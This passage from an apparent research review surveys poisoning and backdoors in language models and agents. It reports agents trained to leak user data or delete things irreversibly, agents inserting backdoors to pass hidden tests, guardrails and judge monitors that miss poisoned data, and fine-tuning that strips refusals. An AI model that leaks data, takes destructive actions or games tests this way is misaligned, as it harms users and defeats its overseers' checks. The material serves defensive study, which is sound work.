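Fine-tuning on poisoned records still made the agents better at ordinary tasks. On the retail tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 22.6% before fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning, and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% of the records poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned models as matching the clean ones, and the six-point gap here is small enough to be chance. A developer who had only the poisoned dataset would see a 13-point improvement and have no clean model to compare it with.

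The team had four guardrail models, which are models trained to flag unsafe content, screen the data before fine-tuning. They caught at most 8% of the records that a data supplier had poisoned. On the records from poisoned environments, which contain the injected text, the results varied more:

| Screening model | WebArena, poisoned records caught | WebArena, clean records flagged | τ-Bench, poisoned records caught | τ-Bench, clean records flagged |
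|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench records because customer service involves addresses and payment details. AprielGuard did well on WebArena but would still miss about 380 poisoned records, more than the 225 that had some effect in the data supplier test. On τ-Bench, the best screener would miss 158, and 100 were enough in that earlier test. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the attack would survive screening. That is likely for τ-Bench, but they did not retrain a student on the screened data, and the thresholds come from a different kind of poisoned record.

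Guardrails that monitor the agent as it works did little better. The team tested two that end a task when they detect something suspicious. With the most heavily poisoned models, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 94–95% of the time on WebArena.

General-purpose models acting as judges gave erratic results. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. The larger GPT-5 caught 29% on WebArena and 23% on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to context, since sending data to a server is often legitimate and whether it counts as a leak depends on what the user requested. The judges' instructions may also have contributed, because they listed data exfiltration attempts among the things to look for on WebArena but not on τ-Bench.

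The weight inspection method, called Watch the Weights, starts from the difference between the fine-tuned and original parameters,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

It extracts the main directions of change from this difference, measures how strongly normal inputs activate them, and flags inputs outside the normal range. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, which makes it useless as configured. These false alarms occurred mainly because the sample of normal inputs differed from the tasks the agent later received.

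Other inspection methods look more promising for simpler backdoors. TechForge (2026), a technology publisher, reports that a Microsoft scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. An agent that leaks whatever data a user provides has no such fixed output.

### Authentic records with an outsider's instructions

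The authorized teacher produces every record from a poisoned environment, and nobody alters the records afterwards. If the developer had the teacher's system sign each record, every signature would be valid, because a signature establishes who produced the data and that it has not changed since, but not whose instructions the producer was following.

In computer security, this is called a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider induces to use its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. The teacher has write access to the training set. When it follows an instruction on the web page, the page's author, who has no such access, can use the teacher's without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

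A developer could deal with a dishonest data supplier by refusing data from unknown suppliers or tracing bad records to the one responsible. If the environment is poisoned, tracing a bad record only identifies the developer's own teacher as its source. To find the attacker, the developer would also need to know which pages and tool outputs the teacher had read before each action. Even then, someone would have to notice that the action served the page's author rather than the user.

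### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could find the harmful action in the poisoned agent records, but a teacher model can sometimes pass a trait to a student through data that contains no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method: a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes acquires the same enthusiasm for cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

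*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that preferences, dispositions and misalignment, not just favorite animals, pass to the student even after filtering has removed every semantic trace of them. It adds demonstrations on seven new tasks. No attacker is necessary, since a developer can unknowingly pass on a flaw in its own teacher.

The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, with squared error as the loss, changes the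 student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$\delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models start from different parameters, $\delta$ no longer describes a small change to the student, and the argument fails.

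Later work examines how the trait passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the teacher's trait acts like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a vector with a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal is in a few tokens, at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly stops the transfer.

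The effect may also depend on LoRA, a common way of training adapters, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* indicates. The experiments on OpenAI's models can't be used to tell whether it does, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Unsafe habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's unsafe habits pass to a student in the same way. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher to prefer irreversible actions, such as deleting an account instead of suspending it. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that called for no deletion, such as listing files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns related to deletion, and trained a student on the rest.

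The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules, with both destructive and reversible actions available. Two control students learned from teachers without the habit. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the original deletion tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion. In a second test, the agent could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect.

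| Student | Destructive action first, single decision | Destructive action first, several steps | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls matter because the single-decision test exaggerates the effect. Learning from any of these teachers made a student commit to an action sooner, and some of those actions were destructive. When the students could investigate, the controls chose a destructive action first about as often as the original model did. The deleting teacher's student did so 20 percentage points more often than the reversible control.

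The results varied widely between training runs. Three students of the deleting teacher scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the single-decision test. Students took destructive actions mainly when the instructions left the choice open. In nearly all conditions, they took a destructive action on no more than 3% of the tasks that explicitly forbade it.

Evidence that the habit crossed between model families is weak. When a Qwen student learned from the Llama teacher, its rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but in one of three runs the rate ended below the original model's. Imitation in general could account for the 9-point increase, since learning from random tasks raised the Llama student's rate by 15 points.

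Reading the data more carefully did not help. A second model, told to flag anything that hinted at disposal, removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average destructive rate afterwards was 41.8%. Dang and colleagues suggest that the earlier filter could itself have passed on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so which tasks remained could reflect the habit even if each remaining plan was harmless. However, larger models inherited the habit even though this filter kept most of their data.

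The team trained a teacher with a backdoor that made it destroy things mainly when a trigger phrase was present, and its students inherited none of this behavior. But this teacher had learned the behavior less strongly, so a firmly learned backdoor might still transfer.

### Different base models

Most attempts to pass a trait between unrelated models have failed or had weak effects. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found substantially weaker transfer between different models than within the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes an exception when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

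That exception comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). Student models learned to admire a person, country or religion from general question-and-answer data written by a different model and filtered to remove references to the target. GPT-4.1, trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3, named Ronald Reagan as its favorite in 80% of test questions. The figure was 64% after a judge model with a full description of the attack had screened the data, and 60% when another model had reworded every answer. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

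These datasets consisted entirely of the biased teacher's answers. In smaller tests, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered for refusal backdoors, rather than the share, but this bias has no trigger, so clean answers can dilute it. An outsider who supplies a small share of a large dataset should therefore have little effect, but someone who controls the teacher could have a large one. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, poisoning half the examples, but did not report how far clean data would dilute it.

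Testing the finished model worked better than filtering its data. When the team asked the models direct questions, a judge noticed something wrong in every evaluation of the openly biased models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method did much worse on models whose bias had a trigger.

### Coding agents, demonstrations and incidents

Poisoned training data is more dangerous in coding agents because they run commands on a user's computer. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead such agents to execute an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (2026) points out that users can easily replace an agent's model with a version from a public repository, and that no established procedure certifies such a version as free of backdoors. It also found that compromising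 a coding agent takes a more complex attack than compromising a chat model.

Outsiders can also attack agents through benchmarks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a set of tasks. When poisoned tasks merely allowed a backdoor in the code, neither of the two tested models developed tools that inserted one. When solutions needed the backdoor to pass hidden tests, the best-scoring agent put it in 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks.

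In all these experiments, researchers planted the poison themselves. The confirmed incidents mostly involve ordinary malicious code:

- Attackers have uploaded model files to public repositories that run a program as soon as someone loads them, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026).
- In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's software for building agents contained code that stole login credentials, as reported by Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*.
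- Researchers have also confirmed malicious add-on skills for agents, some of which combine stolen credentials with control over the agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that such attacks are often more reliable than learned backdoors.

Pliny the Liberator's text in DeepSeek R1's training data remains the closest reported case of an outsider changing a model's safety behavior through its data. Microsoft has shown that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in an agent, but the company has not seen anyone use the technique, according to Kobie (2026) in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because the usual scanners of model files look for malicious programs, not learned backdoors.

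## Marking the developer's safety examples with a secret

A fine-tuning service lets paying customers change an already aligned model. The customer uploads examples and uses the resulting model through the provider's servers, without receiving its parameters. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, and in 2023 that many were enough to remove most of a model's refusals.

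### How little data it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

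| Customer's data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

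The starting figures vary because each dataset had its own system prompt. The obedience row shows the worst result from several lengths of training. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the obedience examples.

The last two rows involve no attack. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models forgot some of their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicted with it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 checkpoints from two base models, also reports lower safety after fine-tuning, along with less consistent safety scores. A small difference in scores between two fine-tuned models may therefore mean little.

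A provider can respond by mixing refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 10 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1%. With 100 safety examples it fell to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. With Alpaca as the fine-tuning data, adding 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

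### What providers do now

OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks* guide. Microsoft described two checks in an earlier version of its Azure documentation. If the training data contained harmful content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job failed. After training, Azure tested the new model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it.

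The second check matters because harmless-looking data can pass the first and still weaken refusals. But testing the finished model can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 ordinary refusals. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) give an AI agent the customer's dataset and the model before and after training, and the agent scores the risk of the job before release. They tested the agent on eight attacks and report that it can detect harmful fine-tuning.

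The existing checks sometimes frustrate legitimate customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a model failed after training on a dataset that had passed before. Another customer complains in *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI rejected training files as unsafe even though their content was clean.

OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Under the schedule on its *Deprecations* page, the platform closed on May 7, 2026 to organizations new to fine-tuning, and on July 2 to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The notice does not give safety as a reason.

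### Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment

Wang, Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024), in *BackdoorAlign*, use a backdoor to protect refusals instead of removing them. Their method, Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, has three steps:

1. The provider writes a few safety examples and puts a secret string of 150 random tokens at the start of each.
2. It adds these to the customer's data, leaves the customer's own examples unchanged, and fine-tunes the model on the mixture.
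3. After release, its servers put the same secret before every conversation, whether or not the request is harmful.

Each example consists of a system prompt $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and an answer $a_i$. With $N$ examples from the customer, $M$ from the provider, and $z$ for the secret, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=N+1}^{N+M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid z \,\|\, s_i, u_i),$$

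where $\|$ joins two pieces of text. The training update still has no term for origin. The provider puts the origin into the prompt instead, in a form that the customer cannot imitate without knowing $z$.

In the main experiment, the customer's data consisted of 100 harmful examples, and the provider added 11 refusals marked with a secret, one for each category of harm in the test set. Wang and colleagues compared this with adding the same refusals without the secret. They tested the models on 275 harmful questions and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The harmfulness score is GPT-4's average rating, from 1 to 5. ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MT-Bench (open-ended tasks, scored out of 10) measure usefulness.

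| Model | Condition | Harmfulness | Attack success | ARC-Challenge | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Original | 1.11 | 3.3% | 51.2% | 7.16 |
| | Attacked, no defense | 4.68 | 94.9% | 51.1% | 6.02 |
| | Attacked, plain refusals | 2.49 | 34.9% | 50.7% | 6.32 |
| | Attacked, refusals with secret | 1.22 | 3.6% | 51.9% | 6.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original | 1.25 | 5.5% | 82.5% | 8.56 |
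| | Attacked, no defense | 4.86 | 75.6% | 69.8% | 8.38 |
| | Attacked, plain refusals | 4.55 | 60.0% | 70.9% | 8.22 |
| | Attacked, refusals with secret | 1.73 | 14.9% | 69.2% | 8.46 |

On Llama 2, the secret restored refusals almost completely. The defended model failed on 10 of the 275 questions, compared with 9 for the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo remained clearly worse than before the attack. The harmful data caused most of the loss in usefulness, and the secret added little. But neither benchmark focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, so these scores would not show whether the secret makes a model too cautious.

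In a more realistic case, the customer uploads mostly useful data. Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a real task and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the mixture.

| Task | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, plain refusals | Attack success, refusals with secret | Task score, no defense | Task score, refusals with secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing dialogues | 72.0% | 22.6% | 10.6% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
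| Writing database queries | 55.6% | 14.6% | 6.9% | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The task score measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, the secret reduced how often the model answered without refusing, from 6.6% to 0.7% on the first task and from 8.7% to 0.7% on the second. The method therefore also protects customers who weaken a model's safety by accident.

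The method adds little computation. On one graphics processor, the 11 examples lengthened each pass through the data from 16.4 to 18.8 seconds. The provider also has to process 150 more tokens in every conversation.

### Why eleven examples are enough

A provider needs many plain refusals because they compete directly with the customer's harmful examples. Wang and colleagues used 300 to lower the attack success rate on Llama 2 to 4.7%.

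Like an attacker's trigger, the secret removes the competition between conflicting training examples, and the provider then makes sure the secret is always present. Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples may even strengthen the association between the secret and safe behavior, since they show unsafe behavior without the secret. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect for attackers' backdoors.

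Two control tests support this account. Putting the secret before conversations with a model trained on plain refusals lowered attack success only from 34.9% to 33.1%, so the random text has little protective effect of its own. Wang and colleagues also tried using readable safety instructions, like those in ordinary system prompts, as the secret. These worked nearly as well as the random text, with attack success at 7.3% to 7.6%, but a customer might guess them.

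According to the paper, harmless questions should keep getting normal answers because the original model does not tend to refuse them, and 11 examples about harmful requests are too few to change that. The benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation.

The defense's performance depended on the choice of safety examples. In the main result, the 11 safety questions came from the same collection as the test questions. When a language model wrote the safety questions instead, attack success on Llama 2 rose from 3.6% to 20.7%. A provider facing kinds of harm that its examples don't resemble would probably see a rate closer to 20.7%.

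### If the secret leaks or goes missing

A secret that the provider places in every conversation may leak. The password tests by Chen, Li and colleagues showed that prompt injections can extract protected text from a system prompt even after hierarchy training. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens to prevent guessing, but they did not test what happens if the tokens leak.

A user who learns the secret gains little by typing it into a chat, since the secret makes the model more likely to refuse. The danger is in further training, because according to OpenAI's guide, a customer can start a new job from a model that an earlier job produced. A customer who knew the secret could upload harmful examples that contain it and weaken its link to refusal. To prevent this, the provider could generate a new secret for every job and reject uploads that contain an old one. This defense is inferred from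 how the method works, and no experiment here confirms it.

Wang and colleagues tested the protected Llama 2 model without the secret, and its attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. That is well below the undefended model's 94.9%, so the safety examples had some general effect, but it is no longer close to the original model's rate. On a hosted service, the secret should be missing only if the provider makes a mistake. If the provider hands over the parameters, or someone steals them, whoever runs the model can leave the secret out.

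### Rival triggers and customers' system prompts

A customer could also plant a backdoor of their own, with a different trigger. Every triggered request would then reach the model together with the provider's secret. Suppose the log-odds of complying with a harmful request are $c$ normally, that the secret lowers them by $b$, and that the attacker's trigger raises them by $t$. With both present, the log-odds are

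$$c - b + t.$$

The provider's examples make $c - b$ negative and the attacker's make $c + t$ positive, but no training example contains both signals, so the data does not determine the sign of their combined sum, $c - b + t$. The attacker wins if $t$ exceeds $b - c$. Real models may not simply add the signals, which makes the result even harder to predict.

Wang and colleagues did not try this attack. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that survived an equal number of refusals, but those refusals were not marked with a secret.

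*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that several triggers in one model can interfere with each other. The team installed four useful behaviors, none of them an attack, each with its own trigger in the system prompt. All four still worked when combined in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 2, however, the trigger that controlled access to restricted answers became much less reliable, and the team found that stronger behaviors can override weaker ones.

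The provider could write safety examples that place the secret next to unfamiliar text, to teach the model that the secret takes precedence. This is untested, and it might not work against a kind of trigger that the examples lack. A different approach would be to limit which parameters a customer can change. The secret also may not protect against a backdoor that was in the model before the customer fine-tuned it. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security found that defenses built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

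Many services let customers write their own system prompts. The provider can still put the secret first, but the customer can follow it with text instructing the model to obey every request. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this with an attack that trained the model on such a prompt together with harmless examples. The defense cut attack success from 89.5% to 0.4% on Llama 2 and from 48.7% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is good evidence that the defense works when the provider can see the prompt in the customer's training data. It is weaker evidence for prompts that customers write after training, because the safety examples in the main experiment used the same system prompt as the customer's data.

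*Backdoor4Good* also tested whether protective triggers survive later training. Each model first trained on 200 examples with a trigger and 200 without. For the safety behavior, the trigger then produced the intended refusals 100% of the time in all four models, and the refusals almost never appeared without it. That is good only if the models still refuse harmful requests in some other way when the trigger is absent.

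The team then fine-tuned the models again without the triggered examples. General instruction data mostly left the behaviors intact, but programming data weakened some of them. Safety behaviors were more fragile in certain models. Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that protection is weakest when the later data contains strong or competing system instructions, and they recommend the approach only where the developer keeps control of the system prompt. Wang and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem by training on the safety examples together with the customer's data, but the provider has to repeat this for every new fine-tuning job.

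### Learning which sources to trust

Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment works only while the secret is in the prompt. Marking data by its source could offer more lasting protection if the model learned during training to absorb more from reliable sources. The model would then need no mark when people use it. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their method could help in a developer's original safety training, where such marks would be most useful.

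Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the basic idea on facts about famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias, then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The first stage combined questions and answers about the aliases with definitions of the form "tag, alias, name". One tag, a random string, always came with definitions that matched the answers. Another always came with definitions that contradicted them.
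2. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. It had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It also appeared in Llama 2 and other models, and it was stronger in larger Pythia models.

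Training therefore can depend on origin even though the update has no term for it. A small step on a definition $d$ changes the log-probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ by about

$$\eta \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(d).$$

If a tag changes the direction of the second gradient, it changes how much the model learns from the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions after the first stage and found that the two gradients were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, though they do not know exactly why. The effect faded as the number of examples per training step grew, but the models also learned less overall.

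The experiments used artificial data about facts and did not test refusals or backdoors, so it is uncertain how well this would work against poisoning. Developers would also have to attach the tags themselves, because an attacker who could write the trusted tag would get the same benefits. To do that, they would need to know where each example came from, and cryptographic signatures could help establish this.

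A model may also learn to discount a source that has often been wrong without becoming wary of a new one. In one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen produced better answers than definitions with the reliable tag, but the reliable tag did better when the team trained on both stages at once.

Most poisoned datasets are also almost entirely accurate. In another experiment, the team made the tags imperfect, so the reliable tag sometimes came with a false definition. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition matched the answers, so it learned false definitions that carried the reliable tag. A contributor who supplies 200 poisoned examples among 100,000 is right 99.8% of the time. If the result carries over to safety training, a tag whose reliability the model learns from its past accuracy would increase this contributor's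 influence.

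## Teaching safety in a separate stage or from a separate source

Tags and secrets mark the safety data but leave it in the same training run as everything else. A developer can separate safety data from outside data further by teaching safety earlier, during pretraining, or later, after the model has finished training on outside data. The developer can also let outside data change only some of the parameters, or generate the safety data from a short document that a few people write and review.

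### Refusals and moral lessons in pretraining

Safety fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has already read a great deal of harmful text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, moved part of the safety teaching into pretraining itself. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team treated the unsafe parts in three ways:

- A language model rewrote moderately unsafe text to explain the risks and the context.
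- It turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles that draw a moral lesson.
- A warning tag appeared at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the tag.

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them all ordinary safety fine-tuning, after which the models refused harmful requests about equally well. The team then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested them again.

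| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

The math problems nearly quadrupled the failure rate of the model with standard pretraining, while the model with the full treatment changed little. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the search procedure, so 20.0% is the safer guide to what the data achieved. The later fine-tuning also used harmless data, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would hold up if someone trained it on harmful answers.

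The best time to introduce this material is less clear. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026) introduced it at the start of a 600-billion-token pretraining run, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, again with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With ordinary text generation, the later starts produced the safest models before any fine-tuning, and a model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After math fine-tuning, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. With the tag-based search, starting at the beginning always worked best.

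Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, taught a broader disposition by adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model was then tested on several thousand scenarios, each with a choice of two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. Measured before post-training, the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no documents.

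The difference persisted after both models trained further on the same 2.15 million conversations, twice, and 270,000 preference pairs. With instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. The test used multiple-choice questions and the later training was clean, so the result provides little evidence about resistance to an attacker.

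### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removing dangerous text from pretraining data can also protect against misuse. Most leading developers already use basic data filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this filtering resists an attacker who has the model's parameters. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

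The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. No defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

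Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical text the model needed to match an unfiltered model. With about 1 billion parameters, it needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as many, up from 3 times at 113 million parameters. The barrier is still low, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

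Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing information is what slows the attacker. The same model can have many sets of parameters that give identical outputs but learn at different speeds. Suppose an output depends only on the product $uv$ of two parameters. Multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 changes nothing about the output. But one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the product by about

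$$\Delta(uv) \approx -\eta\, g\,(u^2 + v^2),$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. If $u$ and $v$ both start at 1, the bracket equals 2. After the rescaling it is about 100, so the model learns 50 times as fast.

Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned them for 293 steps on questions about the filtered subject.

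| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions. On new questions a six-point gap remained, though scores varied by about that much between runs. Some of the protection may therefore be real, and 293 steps is a much shorter attack than the original 10,000. But slow relearning in one test doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

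Even if filtering keeps harmful knowledge out of a model, it seems to do little to make the model refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues took two models from Maini's team, one pretrained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for harmful content, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples for five passes. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this attack, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of harmful examples. They suggest that filtering suits precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can pick up a general willingness to comply from almost anywhere. The 43.8% failure rate of the model trained on only the safest text fits this explanation. It is still unknown how well training on the refusals and moral lessons would hold up under the same attack.

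### Pretraining has more outside writers

The experiment by Tice and colleagues also shows the weakness of teaching safety in pretraining. When the researchers removed most text about AI from the web data, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Ordinary writers had apparently made the model worse unintentionally. If a developer's documents can shape a model's disposition at this stage, documents from the public can too.

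Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Persistent pre-training poisoning of LLMs* (ICLR 2025) that adversarial behavior planted in a small fraction of the pretraining text could survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tested chatbots, which only produce text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extends the work to agents that run commands on a user's computer. The researchers pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned text was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program when a trigger is present.

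All training after pretraining was clean. The models went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, which together included about 15,000 safety examples and 9,369 safety preference pairs. After the last stage, the results for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request were as follows:

| Model size | Prompts with a success in at least one of 32 samples | Successes per single sample |
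|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The two columns come from the same answers. The team had each model answer every prompt 32 times. If prompt $j$ sets off the attack with probability $p_j$ in one sample, the expected values over $m$ prompts are

$$\text{any of 32} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_j)^{32}\right], \qquad \text{single sample} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j.$$

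A prompt that works 1% of the time therefore has a 27.5% chance of counting as a success under the first measure. The team prefers that measure because an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The right figure for the risk in a single encounter is 50.9%.

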